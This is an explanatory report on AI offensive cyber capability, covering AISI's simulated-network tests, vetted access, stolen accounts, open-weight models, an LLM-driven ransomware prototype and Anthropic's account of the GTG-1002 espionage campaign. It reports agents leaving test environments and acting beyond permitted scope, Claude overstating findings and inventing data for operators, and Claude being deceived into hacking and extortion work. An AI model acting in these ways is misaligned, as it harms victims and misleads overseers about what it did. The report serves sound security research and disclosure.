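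By late 2025, AISI had found weaknesses in the safeguards of every system it tested, although its *Frontier AI Trends Report* found that experts needed 40 times as much effort to get past one model's safeguards as those of a model released six months earlier. *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* (Poireault, 2026) reports that after a safeguard failure led the US government to impose export controls, Anthropic added a classifier that blocks the technique behind that failure over 99% of the time.

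Developers also reserve their most dangerous capabilities for customers they have vetted. Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 are the same underlying model, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). Everyone can use Fable, which has strong safeguards on cybersecurity and biology. Organizations that do defensive security or biomedical research can apply for Mythos. OpenAI limited Astra's most advanced security functions to a small group of testers. It also committed $1 billion to subsidized access, training and support for defenders of essential services, according to its *Daybreak for Frontline Defenders*.

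Vetting also keeps powerful tools from defenders who don't qualify, as OpenAI acknowledges. Saxe (2026), in *Restrictive AI cyber policy around both closed and open models*, argues that this drawback outweighs the benefits. He expects attackers to avoid models whose developers watch for abuse and to use open-weight ones instead, so that limits on closed models mainly hurt defenders. He would make the strongest closed models widely available, with monitoring and a rapid response to abuse.

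Saxe is right that a determined attacker has alternatives, but many attackers evidently use closed models. The people behind the 832 accounts that Anthropic banned in the year to March 2026 had all chosen a monitored service. Some may not have known how to run a model themselves, and others may have wanted the best one available. Safeguards can at least slow such people down, even if they do little against a skilled group with its own hardware.

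### Stolen and resold access

An attacker who can't get a language model account, or doesn't want to pay for one, can steal access to somebody else's. Security companies call this "LLMjacking". Google Threat Intelligence Group's *The Rise of LLMJacking* (2026) describes underground markets for stolen credentials and victims with hundreds of thousands of dollars in fraudulent cloud charges. *Cybercriminals hijack LLM access, racking up bills* (Sugue, 2026) reports that in some cases the charges passed $100,000 in a single day. The victims included companies in finance, retail, technology and transport.

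Thieves may use a stolen AI account themselves or sell access to it. According to TechRadar's *Hackers are using 'LLMjacking attacks' to hijack company AI usage*, some set up proxy services that pass other people's requests through the stolen account. Antipov (2026), in *Полмиллиона запросов за 8 часов*, describes hackers who sold unlimited AI use for $60 and left the victim with a bill for nearly $1 million. The article's title refers to half a million requests in eight hours, or about 17 per second.

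Many buyers of stolen access probably just want cheap AI, and we can't tell from the size of the bills how much of the use is for hacking. For an attacker, though, stolen access means that somebody else pays for the many attempts a long attack requires, and that the developer's records point to the victim instead. The model's own safeguards still apply, but a thief who stole an account in a vetted program would get the version with fewer limits. The security of vetted access therefore depends on how well the organizations that have it protect their accounts.

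### Open-weight models

Once an open-weight model is released, its developer cannot ban users or withdraw it, and users can remove its safety training. AISI calls the resulting risk of misuse persistent and irreversible. Even when left intact, safety training may do little to prevent misuse. In AISI's tests of two open-weight models, refusals were barely an obstacle, and Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting exploits or attacks on a simulated network.

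The main limit on attackers who rely on open-weight models has been those models' weaker capabilities compared with closed ones. AISI measured the gap in cyber skills by finding which earlier closed model each open-weight model matched. The strongest open-weight model in mid-2026, China's GLM-5.2, performed about as well on 70 short tasks as closed models released four months before it. In simulated networks, where an agent has to sustain a long attack, it matched a closed model nearly seven months older. AISI therefore puts the lag at four to seven months, down from six to ten months for models released between January and September 2025.

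Open-weight models lag further behind in the networks, as one would expect if they were weaker at planning than at single tasks, but AISI is less certain of that result because it comes from fewer tests. AISI also cautions that the lag may change. Two closed models from April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, brought some of the largest jumps in cyber skills AISI had seen. At a lag of four to seven months, open-weight models would have matched them between August and November. Kimi K3, released in July, was better than GLM-5.2 but still well below the best closed models.

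Kimi K3's successor, Kimi K3.1 Pro, followed in October. It is Kimi K3 with much more training, according to Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog*, and anyone can download it from Moonshot AI's *Kimi-K3.1-Pro* page on the model-sharing platform Hugging Face. With 2.8 trillion parameters, it is far too large for an ordinary computer, so an attacker would need expensive hardware or a cloud account, possibly a stolen one.

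During this extra training, Moonshot noticed the model getting steadily better at finding and exploiting flaws. The company traced this to security material in the general training data and to security exercises in the later, trial-and-error stage. It removed both from the training of the version it planned to release, but kept the general programming tasks. AsiaOne quotes Moonshot as aiming not to "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability" with open weights.

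Moonshot then compared versions trained with and without this material on its own exploit-writing test. The model gets a program's source code and a short hint about a recently disclosed flaw, and has three attempts to make the program run code the model chooses (Maier, 2026, *Kimi K3.1 Pro*). The version trained with the security material solved 90.5% of the tasks, and the released version, trained without it, solved 81%. Kimi K3 had solved 33.3% (Constantin, 2026, *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*).

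The removal doubled the failure rate, from 9.5% to 19%, but the released model kept more than four-fifths of the improvement over Kimi K3. Much of what makes a model good at exploits seems to be general skill at programming and problem-solving, which Moonshot did not want to remove. Thinking Machines Lab's *A Safe Path to Open Weights* (2026) treats how to separate dangerous abilities from general intelligence as a research question, and Moonshot's result suggests that leaving out the obvious material separates them only partly.

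The test also covers only one of the abilities an attack requires. The hint spares the model most of the work of finding the flaw, and the test does not involve moving through a network or avoiding detection. Moonshot reports that DeepSeek's V4.1-Flash, another open-weight model, scored 85.7% on the same tasks. As Moonshot intended, Kimi K3.1 Pro therefore did not raise the highest score among open-weight models, but the cut also did not reduce what attackers could already download.

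## How far do AI agents get in controlled tests?

In August 2024, a leading AI model completed one or two of the 32 steps of an attack on a simulated company network before it got stuck. In November 2026, the best model took over a better-defended network in all twelve attempts. Most of the public evidence for this change comes from AISI. AISI started by questioning chatbots in 2023, then moved on to hacking puzzles, and then built whole networks for models to attack, because the models repeatedly became too good for the earlier tests.

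### From puzzles to time horizons

AISI sorts its capture-the-flag tasks into four levels, from ones for technical people without security training to ones for experts. The best models of 2024 could barely complete beginner tasks, and no model completed an expert one before April 2025, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*. Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced in April 2026, succeeded in 73% of its attempts at expert tasks.

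A score of 73% is hard to interpret for anyone who hasn't seen the tasks. AISI therefore also reports a time horizon, the length of task, measured in human expert time, that a model completes at a stated success rate. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* describes the calculation:

1. Each task gets a length, which is the time an expert would need for it. AISI timed experts on more than a third of the tasks and used experts' estimates for the rest.
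2. Each model attempts all the tasks, and AISI records how often it succeeds.
3. From the success rates on short and long tasks, AISI estimates the length at which the model would still succeed 80% of the time.

A common way to do the third step is to fit an S-shaped curve such as *p* = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)^*b*). Here *p* is the chance of success on a task of length *t*, *h* is the length at which the model succeeds half the time, and *b* measures how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. Setting *p* to 80% gives an 80% horizon of *h* × (1/4)^(1/*b*). If *b* is 1 and a model solves half of four-hour tasks, its 80% horizon is one hour. The horizon measures the difficulty of tasks the model can handle, and the model may finish them in a fraction of that time.

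AISI estimated that Claude Sonnet 4.5, a model from September 2025, had an 80% horizon of 16 minutes. It also fitted an exponential curve to the best models' horizons over time. In November 2025, it estimated that these horizons were doubling every eight months, which is almost threefold growth in a year. By February 2026, it estimated that they had been doubling every 4.7 months since late 2024, a rate of almost sixfold a year.

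The trend is based on few models, but leaving out any one of them keeps the February estimate of the doubling time between 4.1 and 5.0 months. Results from METR, a non-profit that calculates time horizons for software engineering, imply a similar doubling time of 4.2 months.

AISI's tasks were then too short to find the limits of two models from April 2026. The longest task takes an expert twelve hours, and only six take eight hours or more. Mythos Preview solved all six every time, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 solved five of them every time. Without tasks long enough for a model to start failing, researchers cannot tell a horizon of twelve hours from one several times as long.

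At a doubling every 4.7 months, growth from 16 minutes to eight hours would have taken nearly two years, but Mythos Preview arrived about half a year after Sonnet 4.5. The comparison is rough because eight hours is a task length that Mythos Preview handled, not a measured time horizon. AISI considers it unclear whether the two models were an isolated jump or the start of a faster trend.

In this test, AISI limits each model to 2.5 million tokens per task and uses a simple harness so that it can compare new models with old ones. When it removes the token limit, success rates become too high to calculate a horizon. The published horizons therefore understate what the models can do on tasks of this kind. However, the tasks are self-contained and cover only some of the skills a real attack requires.

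### Two simulated networks

To find out whether models can put those skills together, AISI built two cyber ranges, which are simulated networks for testing attack or defence. The Last Ones simulates a company network, where a full attack takes 32 steps, from reconnaissance to control of the whole network. Cooling Tower simulates an industrial control system, the kind of equipment that runs machinery in a factory or power station, and the attack takes seven steps. In both, the agent starts with access to the network, so neither tests whether it could get in from outside.

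AISI's *Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* compares seven models released between August 2024 and February 2026. The table shows how the oldest and the best of them performed on The Last Ones, followed by AISI's later result for Mythos Preview.

| Model | Token budget | Average steps completed, of 32 | Complete attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o (August 2024) | 10 million | 1.7 | None |
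| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | 10 million | 9.8 | None |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 100 million | 16 | None |
| Claude Mythos Preview (April 2026) | 100 million | 22 | 3 of 10 |

Agents completed more steps every time AISI gave them a larger computing budget. Raising the budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens increased the number of steps by up to 59%, and AISI saw no sign of a ceiling. Each doubling of the budget added about the same number of steps, slightly less than two for Opus 4.6. An attacker needs no technical skill to get this improvement, only a little money. AISI estimated that a run with Opus 4.6 cost about £65.

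With logarithmic gains, the number of tokens needed for each further step also grows quickly. If the same relationship continued to hold, Opus 4.6 would have needed several hundred times its largest token budget to complete all 32 steps on average. A better model, Mythos Preview, completed six more steps on average than Opus 4.6 with the same 100 million tokens, and became the first model to carry out the whole attack.

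Step counts overstate how close the earlier models came to completing the attack. The best single run in the seven-model comparison completed 22 of the 32 steps, but AISI estimated that those steps would take a human expert only about six of the 14 hours needed for the whole attack.

AISI's April report on Mythos Preview estimates that a human expert would need 20 hours for the same 32 steps, instead of the 14 hours estimated earlier. The higher figure appears to be current, since *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026), a paper on export controls and national AI capability, also gives about 20 hours when it describes the range as AISI and its American counterpart used it in July. On either estimate, the attack would take an expert two or three working days. The six hours for the first 22 steps come from the older estimate, so they cannot be used as a share of the newer one.

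AISI later tested a newer version of Mythos Preview, which completed The Last Ones in six of ten attempts. GPT-5.5 completed it in two of ten attempts in its first published result and three of ten in a later one. Small differences like that mean little with only ten attempts. Three successes in ten are consistent with a true success rate of about 7% to 65%, and six in ten with a rate of about 26% to 88%. An improvement in Mythos Preview is therefore plausible, but the results on The Last Ones alone don't prove it.

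On the seven-step Cooling Tower range, the most recent models in the seven-model comparison averaged between 1.2 and 1.4 steps, and none got further than three. The first version of Mythos Preview also failed to complete the range, but the newer version completed it in three of ten attempts, the first time any model had done so. The first version's failure is weak evidence about whether AI can attack industrial equipment, because the model got stuck in the part of the range that consists of ordinary computers.

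By July, the ability to carry out an intrusion autonomously from end to end was no longer limited to a few closed models, at least against weakly defended company networks. *Sovereign by necessity?* draws this conclusion from the British and American assessment of Kimi K3, an open-weight model.

All these results came from tests with weak defences, which limits what they show. Neither range has active defenders or a penalty for setting off alarms, so AISI concluded only that Mythos Preview could attack small, vulnerable company networks once somebody had given it access. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) judged in March 2026 that attacks by the models of the time were noisy and fairly easy to detect.

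*AgentCyberRange* (2026), a set of test networks that includes defences on individual machines, produced mixed results in June. Agents exploited real flaws in web software, moved through company-like networks and altered their malicious code to get past the defences. They also missed less obvious ways in, lost track during long attacks after the initial break-in, and left signs that could alert defenders. Their results varied considerably between runs, and the study found them far from reliable at carrying out an attack from start to finish. Five months later, AISI tested models on a network with stronger security, and some beat it every time.

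### A network with no planted way in

The designers of The Last Ones deliberately built in a route for the attacker. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports results from Zero Energy, a range with no built-in route. It simulates the network of a fictional company that does sensitive commercial research. AISI built the range with the American security company SpecterOps, and the NCSC reviewed its security design. Zorz (2026), in *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range*, describes a network divided into office, administration and research sections, with a computer reserved for the administrators' most sensitive tasks, protected internal traffic, and security software on the machines.

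The agent started with a network connection but no credentials. Its only guidance was its goal, to gain administrative control of the Windows computers in the research section.

AISI tested three OpenAI models, released between July and November 2026. The oldest, GPT-5.6 Sol, failed every time. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all eleven runs that finished; a twelfth ended early because of a fault in the test equipment. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all twelve of its runs. Its median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra. Constantin (2026) reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* that the fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50.

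The success rate rose from zero to 100% in at most four months. This probably exaggerates the difference in skill, because only complete attacks count. A model that can do every step except one scores zero, and over a long chain a moderate improvement at each step can turn constant failure into frequent success. GPT-6.2 Astra's twelve successes in twelve attempts are also compatible with a true success rate as low as about 74%.

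AISI reported that the models succeeded by forming hypotheses about the protected services, designing experiments to test them, combining what they had learned on different machines, and building or repairing their own tools. It had not seen models behave like this on its earlier ranges. The institute had spent five months building Zero Energy, and its chief executive, Henry de Zoete, wrote that it had expected the range to hold for much longer.

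Zero Energy was easier to attack than a well-run company of the same design would be. Its security software ran automatically, and no person or AI investigated the alerts or removed the intruder. One built-in Windows protection was off because it worked badly with the simulation. The machines also lacked security updates from September 2026 onwards. A mistake in the network's setup gave the models more access at the start than AISI had intended, so the test is weaker evidence than its designers hoped of how well the models can break in from outside. AISI had also switched off the models' cyber safeguards, which members of the public cannot do.

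In other respects, a real company might be easier to attack. Zero Energy is small, with no employees who reuse passwords and none of the old, neglected systems that let the agent into the imaginary company in the earlier example. It also has no cloud services, which most organizations now rely on and which might help or hinder an intruder. Zorz reports that AISI thinks a better harness, a larger budget or a person steering the agent could each improve the results.

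The absence of a security team matters most. GPT-6.2 Astra typically spent more than fifteen hours inside or around the network, and over five even in its fastest run. Alert defenders might have stopped it in that time, but Zero Energy does not test whether they would have.

### The "step change"

The NCSC responded on the same day, December 1, with Peter Haigh's post *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response*, which argues that AI progress changes the risk calculation for every organization. According to KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change*, the post relies mainly on the Zero Energy result. No publicly released model had finished even The Last Ones before April 2026, but by November two had beaten a much harder network.

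The post's conclusions are more moderate than its title. The NCSC thinks it possible, "perhaps likely", that the latest models could break into some British company networks, particularly those that fall short of its recommended security standards. It expects that defenders could usually detect such attacks, and it warns against taking the result as proof that AI can reliably break into any well-protected organization. But it thinks an organization's cyber risk analysis from 2025 or earlier is probably out of date. It also expects open-weight models to reach comparable ability during 2027, based on their usual lag.

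This evidence covers only one range and one company's models, which is narrow support for a claim about AI in general. AISI plans to test models from other developers. Other tests give similar results, at least for GPT-6 Astra. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by Irregular, a company that evaluates AI models' security risks, reports that the model discovered and exploited several zero-days that GPT-5.6 Sol had missed, some of them in widely used software and mobile systems. Its successful runs also cost substantially less, assuming the same price per token. GPT-6 Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, where the best models of mid-2026 had fully exploited about half of the flaws.

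Agents do not always stay within the rules of a test. Gooding reports in *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* that independent tests of the model found actions outside the permitted scope and gaps in monitoring. Forbidden shortcuts make scores harder to interpret. An agent that reaches its goal by a route the testers had ruled out has shown some ability, but perhaps not the one they wanted to measure, and it may have avoided the hardest part of the task, though a criminal would not care which route it took. The shortcuts are also a safety problem for the testers. In several tests in 2026, agents left the test environment and got into real organizations' systems.

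### Agents and professionals on a live network

The networks described so far were all simulated. In *Comparing AI Agents to Cybersecurity Professionals in Real-World Penetration Testing*, Lin, Jones and colleagues (2025) tested AI agents, with permission, on a large university's computer science networks, which had about 8,000 machines and real users. Ten security professionals, paid $2,000 each, searched the same networks for flaws. The agents and professionals all got accounts with a student's access rights and were asked to stay within agreed limits.

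The researchers built their own harness, ARTEMIS, for the comparison. A supervising model plans the work and assigns tasks to other agents, up to eight of which ran at once in the study. Another component checks each finding before ARTEMIS reports it. ARTEMIS also keeps notes and summarizes its progress so it can work for many hours. The researchers scored each participant on how serious the reported flaws were and how much technical skill it took to find and exploit them.

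One version of ARTEMIS, which used models from several companies, came second, ahead of nine of the ten professionals. It reported eleven flaws, nine of them valid (82%). Another version, which used only OpenAI's GPT-5, also reported eleven flaws, but only six were valid. It came seventh, ahead of half of the professionals.

The ARTEMIS version that beat nine professionals cost $59 an hour, almost the same as the $60 the study's summary gives for a professional. The summary also quotes $18 an hour for "certain ARTEMIS variants", but that was the cost of the version that came seventh, which had roughly average skill. In 2025, then, an organization could not get an agent that was both cheap and strong. By November 2026, GPT-6.2 Astra's median cost on Zero Energy worked out at about $11 an hour.

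The experiment also shows how much the harness matters on a real network. With ARTEMIS, GPT-5 beat five of the ten professionals. With Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, which stopped after less than 20 minutes, it beat only two. With the CyAgent harness, it finished behind all ten. Yet on Cybench, a set of capture-the-flag tasks, GPT-5 solved 48.6% with ARTEMIS and 45.9% with CyAgent, a difference the researchers attributed to chance. These tasks are short enough that a model needs little help with planning and memory, so they can fail to reveal differences between harnesses that become decisive when there are thousands of machines to examine.

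ARTEMIS had some advantages over people. When a scan turned up something interesting, ARTEMIS could send an agent to investigate at once while it carried on with the rest. One of the professionals noticed a vulnerable server and never went back to it. ARTEMIS also broke into an old server that the professionals had given up on because modern browsers would not display its page. ARTEMIS worked through text commands, so it did not need a browser.

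ARTEMIS's reliance on text was a handicap elsewhere. It missed a serious flaw that eight of the ten professionals found through a graphical screen. It also misread servers' replies to failed logins and reported that the logins had succeeded.

To find out why ARTEMIS missed certain flaws, the researchers gave the GPT-5 version hints about four of them. It then found each one at least once, so it evidently had the skill to exploit them but had failed to notice them. It also tended to report a flaw and move on, while the best professionals used it to get further into the network. A report may be enough for the network's owner, but an attacker has to use the flaw to get further in.

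The university's IT staff knew about the test and approved suspicious actions that they would normally have blocked. The study therefore shows that agents could find real flaws in a real network, but not whether they could have done so unnoticed. Each score covers ten hours of work, whereas a normal penetration test takes one or two weeks. With ten professionals and a single run of each agent, the ranking could easily change if the study were repeated. The models are also more than a year old.

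### Ransomware that writes its own code

While ARTEMIS looked for ways into machines, *Ransomware 3.0* (Raz, Udeshi and colleagues, 2025) covers a later part of the attack, when ransomware is already running on a victim's computer. It describes a prototype, built at New York University, that contains instructions in ordinary language instead of finished malicious code. When the prototype runs, it sends these instructions to a language model, which examines the computer, writes suitable code for it and composes a ransom demand that fits the victim. The results go back to the model, and no person takes part.

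The model writes the malicious code afresh on each run, so the code differs from one run to the next. This could hinder security software that recognizes malware by comparing it with known samples. But the prototype's behaviour still leaves signs, which Raz and colleagues recorded to help defenders build better detection.

The prototype used open-weight models, so even in August 2025 an attacker would not have needed an account with an AI company. It matters because it showed that the stages can work together. It is weaker evidence of how often such an attack would succeed, because its designers chose the stages in advance and it did not have to break into a defended company on its own. The final stage, the ransom demand, resembles phishing more than hacking because it works only if it persuades a person to pay.

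### Why a trial with people found so little

In *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks*, Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues (2026) instead tested how much better people attack computers when they have AI to help, a difference researchers call uplift. AISI commissioned the trial from RAND, an American research organization, because little was known about how much AI helps non-expert attackers.

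Between September 2025 and January 2026, 157 people with different levels of skill attempted security challenges, including three complete attack chains. Half could use AI models, including GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, and the others worked without AI.

In general, AI made no statistically significant difference to whether people completed a chain. Almost nobody finished the harder chains, with or without AI. On the easiest chain, AI raised the completion rate by 18 percentage points among novices and by five points among people with a technical background. Novices who finished a challenge did so 2.2 times as fast with AI, but this result was not significant either.

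A non-significant result may still reflect a real effect that the trial was too small to confirm. If half of the participants were novices, each group would have had about 40 of them, and chance alone could easily produce a 20-point difference between the groups. AI may therefore have been useless to novices on the easiest chain, or it may have helped them considerably. The results on the harder chains are more informative. Nearly everyone failed, which shows that access to the AI of 2025 did not turn these people into capable attackers.

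The novices gained most on the first questions in each chain. Aguirre and colleagues think AI gave the novices some basic knowledge and the motivation to continue, more than it improved their work throughout. Refusals also hindered them. Half of the people with AI had at least one request refused, and 40% of those needed three or more follow-ups.

RAND published these results on May 28, 2026, weeks after AISI had reported that Mythos Preview could take over a company network alone. The two findings are compatible because they describe different generations of AI. No model named in RAND's trial was newer than August 2025. In AISI's comparison, no model released before March 2026 completed The Last Ones, and even the best run by those models left out more than half of the expert's work. Both studies thus found that the AI of 2025 was not good enough to carry out a whole attack.

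The studies also used AI in different ways. In RAND's trial, a person had to know what to ask, understand the answer, apply it correctly and decide what to do next. A novice could fail at any of these steps even if the model's advice was good. In AISI's ranges, the agent ran its own commands and saw the results, so its performance did not depend on a novice's skill. A trial of people using chatbots may therefore miss much of what the same model could do as an agent. A test of an agent alone may also miss what an expert could do by steering it.

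RAND's follow-up, *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices*, supports this reading. Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues (2026) compared agents with humans and concluded that the AI of April 2026 made offensive skills much more widely available than the models of 2025 had, even to people without special expertise. The study changed both the models and the way of using them, so it cannot show how much each contributed. The distinction hardly matters for a novice with bad intentions, since the newer models and the software to run them as agents become available together.

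## What did the first reported AI-run espionage campaign show?

In mid-September 2025, Anthropic detected suspicious use of its coding agent, Claude Code. It traced the activity to a group it calls GTG-1002, which was using the agent to break into companies and government agencies. Anthropic concluded with high confidence that the Chinese state sponsored the group. In its November 2025 report, *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign*, it described the campaign as the first documented large-scale cyberattack to run largely without human intervention. Nearly all the public evidence about the campaign comes from Anthropic, and security researchers soon disputed how much it proved.

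The group went after about thirty organizations in several countries, including large technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Most of the attempts failed. Anthropic confirmed a "handful" of break-ins, and The Wall Street Journal's *Chinese Hackers Used Anthropic’s AI to Automate Cyberattacks* (2025) reports up to four. The group stole sensitive information in some of them. Anthropic told the newspaper that the group had not broken into the US government, but would not say whether the group had tried. In June 2026, Guru and colleagues added that the group had compromised government and critical infrastructure targets in more than one country.

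### What the agent did and what people decided

Before the attacks began, the group built software that connected Claude to security tools, ran several agents at once and tracked their progress over several days. Most of the tools were open-source programs for penetration testing, and the group mainly wrote code to connect them. The operators misrepresented their purpose to Claude, which Anthropic trains to avoid harmful behaviour. The campaign then went through six phases.

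| Phase | What the agent did | What people decided |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing targets | Very little | Which organizations to attack |
| Reconnaissance | Mapped the systems of several targets at the same time and looked for weak points | What to do next, after reading the results |
| Finding and testing flaws | Identified a flaw, wrote an exploit and checked that it would work | Whether to use the exploit to break in |
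| Credentials and lateral movement | Collected credentials, tested where they worked and mapped the internal network | Whether to use the credentials, and whether to enter especially sensitive systems |
| Collecting data | Searched databases, extracted data and sorted it by its value to an intelligence service | Which data to keep |
| Documentation | Recorded what it had found, taken and done | Apparently, to pass the access on to other teams |

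Anthropic gives two examples of how long Claude and the human operators worked. In the first, Claude spent one to four hours finding a flaw, preparing an exploit, breaking in and exploring the network, while a person spent two to ten minutes reviewing its findings and approving the break-in. In the second, Claude spent two to six hours extracting and sorting the contents of a database, and a person spent five to twenty minutes approving what to take. Anthropic considers this data collection the most autonomous part of the campaign. Claude identified the accounts with the highest privileges, decided which information was valuable, and created a new account on the victim's system so that the group could return.

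In its shorter post under the same title, Anthropic estimates that people had to step in at perhaps four to six critical points per hacking campaign. Jacob Klein, the company's head of threat intelligence, told The Wall Street Journal that a person might tell Claude to continue or stop, or might ask, "Oh, that doesn't look right, Claude, are you sure?" The House Committee on Homeland Security's *Homeland Republicans Request Anthropic, Google, Quantum Xchange Testimony* (2025) calls the operation "AI-Assisted, Partially Autonomous" in its headline, a more cautious label than most press coverage used.

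### How Anthropic found and stopped it

Logan Graham, who leads the Anthropic team that tests its models for dangerous abilities, testified under oath about the campaign to the US House of Representatives on December 17, 2025. According to the hearing record, the House Committee on Homeland Security's *The Quantum, AI, and Cloud Landscape* (2026), one of the company's automated misuse detectors raised an alert within two weeks of the first offensive activity that Anthropic could confirm, and staff immediately began investigating. Over the following ten days, the company banned accounts as it identified them, warned the affected organizations and worked with the authorities. It later improved its classifiers and began building detectors specifically for autonomous attacks.

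Committee member Seth Magaziner asked why detection had taken two weeks. Graham answered that the group was well resourced and had worked hard to hide its activity. An agent that can complete a break-in within hours can make many attempts in two weeks. The bans also could not recover the data the group had already taken, and if it had given other teams access to the victims' networks, those teams could continue without Claude until somebody removed them.

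Anthropic could cut off the group's access to Claude because the model ran on Anthropic's systems. Graham argued that being able to see such use gives the United States a strategic advantage, since a Chinese group with an equally good model of its own would not have exposed itself.

### Break-ins that had not happened

Anthropic found that Claude frequently overstated its findings to its operators and sometimes made up data. It reported credentials that did not work and presented publicly available information as important discoveries. Klein told The Wall Street Journal that Claude also claimed access to internal systems it had not entered.

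Retrying does not help when an error looks like a success. Operators who act on a false report may spend hours planning around access they don't have, or give their superiors worthless documents. The group therefore had to check everything Claude claimed to have found, and Graham told Congress that this limited how effective the operation could be. Anthropic regarded false findings as a remaining obstacle to fully autonomous attacks.

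Anthropic published no error rate, so it is unclear how much work the checking required. In its two examples, people spent two to ten minutes reviewing the results of several hours' work. That is enough time to read a summary and perhaps test one or two claims, but hardly enough to verify everything. The operators may have accepted some errors, or people may have made other checks that the examples leave out.

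Human checks may also help explain how a 2025 AI model could take part in such a campaign. In AISI's later tests, no model from that year completed the 32-step attack on a simulated company network on its own. GTG-1002 did not need its agent to work alone. Its harness kept track of the attack, and people reviewed the results between stages, so a mistake in one stage was less likely to ruin the next.

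### What "80 to 90%" measures

The most widely repeated number from the campaign is that AI did 80 to 90% of the work, but Anthropic has described that number in several ways. In the Anthropic report, it is the share of "tactical" work, which excludes strategic decisions such as the choice of targets. In the Anthropic post, it is the share of the whole campaign. Graham described it in the House Committee on Homeland Security record as the share of work that had previously required people, and in his written statement as the share of the campaign's tasks.

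AI's share of the work can vary greatly depending on whether it is measured by the number of tasks, their importance or the time they take. If an agent looks up nine server names and a person then decides which server to attack, the agent has done 90% of the tasks but perhaps not 90% of what mattered. Measured by time, AI's share would be higher than 80 to 90% in both of Anthropic's examples. People account for 3 to 5% of the total time if the shortest human time is paired with the shortest AI time, and the longest with the longest.

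Anthropic based its estimate on the speed, number and pattern of requests to Claude. It could not see what the operators did away from Claude, such as testing a stolen password by hand or discussing a target, so the total is uncertain even if Anthropic counted the activity on Claude correctly.

The percentage also seems to leave out the work of building the harness. In CyberScoop's *China’s ‘autonomous’ AI-powered hacking campaign still required a ton of human work*, Klein called this the hardest part of the whole system and said it took a lot of human labour. Once the harness existed, an operator could enter a target and click a button. The work of building it matters less the more often a group uses it, so a percentage for the attacks alone is reasonable as long as readers know it excludes that work.

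Klein and Graham also estimated that the operation would otherwise have needed a team of about ten people. Graham described Claude as doing that team's work under one human manager. Ten out of eleven people is 91%, so this may be the same estimate in another form and should not count as separate evidence for the percentage.

Anthropic's post originally claimed that the AI had made thousands of requests per second. The next day, the company corrected this to thousands of requests in total at the peak, "often multiple per second". The corrected rate is too fast for a person to have typed each request, so it supports the claim that software was driving Claude. It doesn't show how many of those requests involved a real choice, or how many an ordinary script could have handled.

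### An extortion case with closer steering

Three months before it disclosed the espionage campaign, Anthropic had reported another case in which an attacker used Claude Code inside victims' networks. Its August *Threat Intelligence Report* (2025) describes a criminal who stole data and threatened to publish it, demanding ransoms from $75,000 to more than $500,000. The operation may have affected at least 17 organizations within a month, including healthcare providers, emergency services, government bodies and religious institutions.

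The criminal gave Claude standing instructions on preferred methods, but Claude also made choices of its own. It helped decide how to get further into a network and which data to take. It then studied the victims' finances to suggest how much to demand, and wrote ransom notes meant to frighten the victims.

In August, Anthropic emphasized how many decisions Claude had made. In November, it contrasted the same case with GTG-1002, saying that people had remained "very much in the loop" and directed the earlier operation. It also noted that the criminal had started with access through compromised VPNs, the remote connections employees use to reach an internal network. GTG-1002's agent more often had to break in itself, and its operators intervened less, even though they were attacking many targets at once.

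The two descriptions of the August case can both be true, since an agent can make many small decisions while a person watches and redirects it. But the emphasis easily changes depending on what the case is compared with, so a count of which decisions the agent made and which people made would be more useful than words like "autonomous".

The extortionist may have hit four times as many organizations as GTG-1002, but the two chose their targets differently. The extortionist scanned thousands of VPN connections and attacked whoever was vulnerable, while GTG-1002 chose particular organizations, some of which were presumably well defended. The difference in numbers therefore doesn't show that closer steering works better.

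### The critics' case

The main complaint was that outsiders could check very little of Anthropic's November report. It contained no indicators of compromise, which are traces such as internet addresses and file fingerprints that other organizations can look for in their own networks. Reports on cyberattacks usually include them. CyberScoop reported that Kevin Beaumont, a British security researcher, wrote on LinkedIn that the report contained nothing readers could act on. The University of Melbourne's *An AI lab says Chinese-backed bots are running cyber espionage attacks* makes the same criticism. BleepingComputer asked Anthropic for technical information and got no answer.

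The Stack's *Backlash over Anthropic AI cyberattack paper mounts* quotes a security specialist known as djnn, who pointed out that Anthropic had not named the tools, the stolen information or the organizations at risk. The article contrasts this with an October 2025 report by the security company Volexity on another group with suspected links to China. Volexity also concluded that the attackers used language models, but it published indicators and explained its reasoning, citing the attackers' "nonsensical decisions". Anthropic's rival OpenAI had matched attackers' behaviour to the ATT&CK framework in a report of its own.

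Klein replied that Anthropic had shared indicators privately with technology firms, research labs and others with which it has information-sharing agreements. Graham repeated this under oath. Private sharing can protect the recipients without telling the attackers what investigators know. But it does not help a hospital or small firm outside those agreements, and it leaves the public unable to check Anthropic's account.

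Jen Easterly, a former director of the US cybersecurity agency CISA, credited Anthropic with disclosing the campaign but asked which tasks AI had sped up compared with standard tools, how often people had intervened and how reliable the results had been. Graham's testimony partly answered her second question by describing when people had to approve a step. It did not include a count of interventions or errors, or a comparison with an attack that used the same tools without AI.

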